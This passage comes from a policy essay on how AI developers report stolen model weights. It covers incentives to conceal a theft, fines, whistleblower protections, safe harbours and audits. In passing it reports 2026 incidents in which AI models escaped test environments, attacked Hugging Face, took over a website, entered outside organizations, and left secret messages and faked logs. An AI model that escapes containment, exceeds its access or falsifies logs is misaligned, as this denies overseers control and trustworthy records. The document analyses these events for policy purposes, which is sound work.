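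But the recipients need the information for different reasons. Investors want to know what the theft will cost, and a data protection authority wants to know whose information the thief can extract. CISA can compare the intrusion with attacks on companies outside the AI industry. Mascellino quotes a statement by Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, that "one organization's detection is another's protection." If the thief got in through widely used login software, CISA may be the best-placed recipient to warn the software's other users.

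A general cyber agency may not understand what was stolen. If a company reports that an intruder took two terabytes of proprietary data, that could be a film studio's archive or a model that can find flaws in hospital software. Only an agency with AI expertise is likely to ask whether the stolen copy has safeguards, how its abilities compare with those of free models and what the thief would need to run it. A report to CISA alone would therefore be a weak replacement for a report to an AI regulator, even if the deadline and legal trigger were better.

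The sensible compromise is for a developer to submit one short description of the date, the means of entry and the stolen material, which would go to each agency separately. Each agency could then ask its own questions. A box for model weights on CISA's form would let its staff alert an AI agency immediately. The shared system should pass reports on without keeping a permanent copy of every company's weaknesses, because participants at CISA's meetings were already worried about collecting so much sensitive information in one place, according to Fein and colleagues.

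Public filings should stay separate from this system, because a single form with enough detail for security agencies would disclose too much to investors. Investors don't need to know which password the thief used, for example, and the SEC's rule already lets a company leave out technical details that would impede its response.

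## Reasons to keep a breach quiet, and what counters them

A developer that discovers a theft of its weights often has a financial reason to keep quiet. US state fines for not reporting a theft are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue, and they don't apply if the theft has injured nobody. The chance of getting caught and the cost of making a report affect the developer's decision much more than the fines do.

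### When silence is cheaper

A developer that cares only about money gains by reporting a theft if

C < p(L + F + R)

where C is the expected cost of reporting and p is the chance that someone discovers a concealed theft. L is the loss from bad publicity, F is the fine for not reporting, and R is the extra loss for having concealed the theft, such as lawsuits by investors who feel deceived.

Suppose publicity would cost the developer $200 million, the fine is $1 million, concealment would add another $100 million, and the chance of discovery is 10 percent. These figures are invented. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of concealment is

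0.1 × (200 + 1 + 100) = 30.1

If a report immediately becomes public, it costs the developer the full $200 million, so the developer does better by staying silent. If the report is confidential and has only a 5 percent chance of leaking, its expected cost is 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million, and the developer does better by reporting. This is a strong argument for exempting incident reports from public-records laws.

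Raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million adds only $0.9 million to the expected cost of concealment. The fine would have to reach $1.7 billion before a public report was worth making. Raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 30 percent adds $60.2 million. A legislature that wants more reports should therefore focus more on how breaches are discovered than on the size of the fine.

The chance that a concealed breach will be discovered depends heavily on who stole the weights. Spies keep stolen models secret, while hobbyists tend to post them online, so developers have the most incentive to conceal some of the most dangerous thefts. A criminal can also threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays, and a developer that pays cannot check that the criminal has deleted them.

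The formula also leaves out harm to everyone else. If criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the patients, so a choice that is right for the developer's shareholders can be terrible for the public. Executives may not even serve the shareholders well, since they may have left the company if a scandal breaks three years later.

### The fines and who can face them

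| Regime | Maximum fine for failing to report | Who can be fined | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |
| Illinois, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers | Attorney general |
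| EU | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Any provider with the reporting duty | European Commission |

The state figures are upper limits, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is under both California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is less than an hour's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no fine if they don't.

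The state laws also don't clearly penalize a long concealment more than a short one. Under the New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts, a large developer can owe $1,000 for each day it is late filing its disclosure statement, which mostly lists owners and contact details. Neither text sets a daily fine for a late incident report, so hiding a fatal theft for two years might count as a single violation.

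For most thefts, the state fine is zero, because the developer has no duty to report until someone dies or is injured. In the example, that reduces the expected cost of concealment from $30.1 million to $30 million.

The EU's fines are large enough to matter. In the earlier example of a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum was €600 million. If we treat euros as dollars and keep the other figures, a fine of that size raises the expected cost of concealment to 0.1 × (200 + 600 + 100) = $90 million. But the Commission is unlikely to start with the maximum, and it would first have to show that the AI Act required a report, which is doubtful if the theft harmed nobody.

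None of these reporting laws sets a personal fine for the executive who decides to stay silent.

### What companies have done

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story based on two anonymous sources. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

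According to the sources, the executives kept the breach quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they thought the intruder was acting privately, not for another country. The first is a fair reason not to notify customers, but the second is a weak reason not to call the FBI, which is much better placed than a software company to find out who a hacker works for.

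The secret lasted about 15 months after the staff meeting, even though the whole company had heard it. A theft known only to six security engineers and a few executives could probably stay secret much longer.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it.

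Several of the 2026 incidents also became public through outsiders. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed, according to Mission Local. Independent researchers described the activity at RubyGems. GovAI concludes that existing reporting laws have important gaps, since the public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the AI companies' own announcements.

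These cases can't show how often developers hide incidents, because incidents that stay hidden aren't counted. In July, KQED made a similar point about Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, which had not announced any containment failures at the time. They might have had none, or kept quiet about the ones they had.

Research on ordinary cyberattacks gives a better idea of how often companies stay silent. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent after the disclosed attacks and 3.6 percent after the withheld ones. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already put the chance of one at roughly 40 percent.

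The study's interpretation of the gap between 0.7 and 3.6 percent is that companies withheld the more severe attacks, which would have hurt their share prices anyway. If so, the gap does not measure R in the formula, the market's punishment for concealment. This is worrying for weights because the theft of a leading model is among the most severe attacks an AI company can suffer.

The FBI spent seven months secretly inside the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, where it could see the gang's victims without relying on companies to come forward. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20 percent of the victims had reported to law enforcement. In a survey of about 400 IT and security professionals published the same year by the security company Bitdefender, 42 percent said someone had told them to keep a breach quiet when they knew it should be reported,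 and 30 percent said they had done so. The Hive figure is more convincing because Bitdefender sells security products and people may answer such questions loosely.

None of this research is about model weights. Ransomware victims know they've been attacked because their computers stop working, and many have customers who notice. A developer whose weights are copied can keep operating normally, which makes it even easier to keep the breach quiet.

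### Uber's concealed breach

In late 2016 two hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, learned of this while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

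Uber kept the breach secret for a year, until a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed it in November 2017. In 2018 the company agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, compared with the $100,000 it had paid the hackers.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber itself, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach.

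Sullivan's conviction is a serious warning to any security chief, but it applies to fewer situations than it seems to. Uber had a clear duty to notify the drivers whose license numbers the hackers took. Sullivan also actively hid the hack, and the obstruction charge depended on the federal investigation. Someone who tells no one about a theft of weights, when no law requires a report and no investigator has asked, has done nothing comparable. The risk is much greater for a company that is already answering official questions about its security, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in late 2026.

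### Why developers sometimes disclose

Companies have also disclosed plenty of incidents that no clear legal duty required them to disclose. OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack and told EU authorities about it. A day earlier, according to KQED, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. Anthropic and Meta later announced incidents of their own.

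OpenAI may have had little choice but to disclose the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating. Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence of candour. Two of the three organizations that Claude models had entered said they hadn't noticed, so Anthropic could probably have kept at least those two intrusions secret. But it disclosed them when politicians and journalists were already scrutinizing AI companies, and a company that expects an investigation has more reason to disclose first.

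These incidents are also less embarrassing in one respect than a theft of weights, which mainly draws attention to poor security. News that a model broke out of its test environment publicizes the model's abilities.

A developer can still have good reasons to disclose a theft. The FBI gave Hive's victims decryption keys that saved them about $130 million in ransom demands, and it might tell a developer who had its weights or which other companies the thief had attacked. This help reduces C in the formula and, if valuable enough, can make it negative. Police can usually help without publicity, so a developer that would never announce a theft may still report it to them.

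Customers give a developer a weaker reason to disclose. Businesses that send it confidential documents want to know about any intrusion, and they may forgive a developer that tells them more easily than one they catch hiding it. But copying the weights doesn't by itself expose those documents, so many customers would have no obvious reason to ask.

Policy aims can favour disclosure too. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to distill Claude, which supported its argument for tighter export controls. A developer that wants the government to help protect AI companies from spies might likewise disclose a theft by a foreign state to support its case. A developer that is telling legislators its security is already excellent has a reason to keep the theft quiet.

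### Employees who report a hidden theft

Whistleblowers make concealment riskier. In AGORA's copy of the text, SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee", whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

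But the employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Hiding a theft that has injured nobody doesn't violate the reporting rule, so an employee who knew about such a theft would often have to rely on the second ground.

That can work for some models, because the definition includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model. It arguably covers careless storage of a model that could help a thief make a biological weapon. It works badly for a model mainly useful for hacking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't cover the risk of a cyberattack that a human directs, however large the attack.

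LawAI finds other limits in the whistleblower chapter. It is unclear which employees the chapter covers, though an engineer who guards the weight store has a good argument for being covered, because the chapter's wider definition of an incident includes loss of property. The chapter does not cover contractors, so it does not protect an outside analyst who finds an intruder while monitoring the developer's logs. The labour commissioner can impose a fine of at most $10,000 for retaliation, although a dismissed employee can also sue for damages.

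The exclusion of contractors was a late change. The committee analysis on the California State Assembly website lists it next to the cut in the maximum fine. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection.

New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of dangers to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken the law. An analyst in New York might therefore be better protected than one in California. The Illinois act repeats most of California's protections but omits the rule about clear and convincing evidence.

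The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press, but it probably does little for an employee in California. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not have protected the two people who told the New York Times about the 2023 intrusion.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

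The researchers and OpenAI disagree about the reason for the dismissals, as Huo (2026) also reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

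The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the messages or explained which policies the researchers broke, and the researchers might not know everything the company's investigation found. A company can reasonably dismiss someone for sharing secrets carelessly, even if they went to an evaluator it had invited in. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone stole weights.

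The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees can't see the evidence either. An engineer who finds signs of a theft might now hesitate to tell an outside evaluator. SB 53 wouldn't offer much reassurance, since an evaluator such as METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

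In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers. Extending legal protection to contractors, and to conversations with evaluators the developer has appointed, would protect whistleblowers more than the letter does.

### Misleading statements and safe harbours

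The bans on misleading statements make it harder to keep a theft quiet for long. A developer doesn't have to announce the theft, but it does have to keep publishing other information. In California, a large frontier developer must review its framework every year, and whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow the framework. If the company knows that an intruder defeated its security in March, it will struggle to describe that security with the same confidence in September without misleading anyone.

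A developer can hide a harmless theft without violating SB 53, but lying about it can violate the law's ban on misleading statements. A careful lawyer could avoid a violation by making the description vaguer, and the law allows developers to redact details that would endanger their security. The maximum state fine for a misleading statement is also no higher than the one for a missing report. The ban is probably most useful because it gives employees something illegal to report.

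A safe harbour instead lowers the cost of reporting. Suppose officials investigate the developer's security whenever they learn of a theft, and this costs the developer $25 million. The confidential report in the example now costs 10 + 25 = $35 million. Concealment costs only 30.1 + (0.1 × 25) = $32.6 million, because the developer faces the investigation only if someone discovers the theft, so the developer is better off staying silent. If officials promise not to punish the weaknesses that a prompt and candid report reveals, and this saves the developer most of the $25 million, reporting again costs less than concealment.

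GovAI recommends trying safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes the pilot's name before sharing the report. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need one system for learning from incidents and another for holding companies accountable, which is roughly how aviation does it.

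A safe harbour is worth no more than the penalty it removes. A promise to waive a $1 million state fine is worth very little to a company that fears losing $200 million from publicity. A promise from the European Commission could be worth hundreds of millions, so the EU has the most to offer. No authority can promise that customers and investors will forgive the company, and a promise from California wouldn't bind New York or the Commission.

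A generous safe harbour also risks rewarding bad security, because a developer might spend less on guarding its weights if reporting a breach quickly always excused it. Officials could limit the protection to honest mistakes and exclude developers that had knowingly broken their own frameworks. They should also require the developer to fix the weakness, and end the protection if the report turns out to be false.

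### Logs and outside investigators

In 2023, hackers linked to China breached Microsoft's email service and read the email of senior American officials. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the breach because it had paid for extra logs that recorded when someone opened a message and had set up its own alert. Many other customers had no such logs. A record of every read of the stored model weights would be just as useful, but only if someone outside the developer can eventually see it. Otherwise, the developer could use the record to learn about a theft and still hide it.

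The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, then investigated the breach. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key they used. Microsoft told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Without an outside investigator, Microsoft might never have corrected it. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

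AI has no equivalent body, so outside investigators need the developer's permission. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack, but according to Mission Local, it limited them to an 18-day period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigation was still worth having, because they found the secret messages and faked logs. But they couldn't determine what OpenAI knew and when, which is the main question after a suspected concealment.

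GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents to be compulsory. For stolen weights, an investigator would need the access logs from the break-in to the report, and the power to interview the engineers who first saw the evidence. But an investigation can't start until somebody knows about the theft, so compulsory investigations work best alongside regular checks that don't depend on a report.

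Illinois comes closest to such checks. From 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks and public statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident.

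An auditor could still find a hidden theft while examining how the developer protects its weights. If the theft happened because the developer ignored its framework, the auditor would have to describe this in its report, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving it. But if the developer followed its framework and lost the weights anyway, the act does not clearly require the auditor to mention the theft. The legislature could fix this with one sentence requiring auditors to list every known case of unauthorized access to weights and send the list to the state confidentially.
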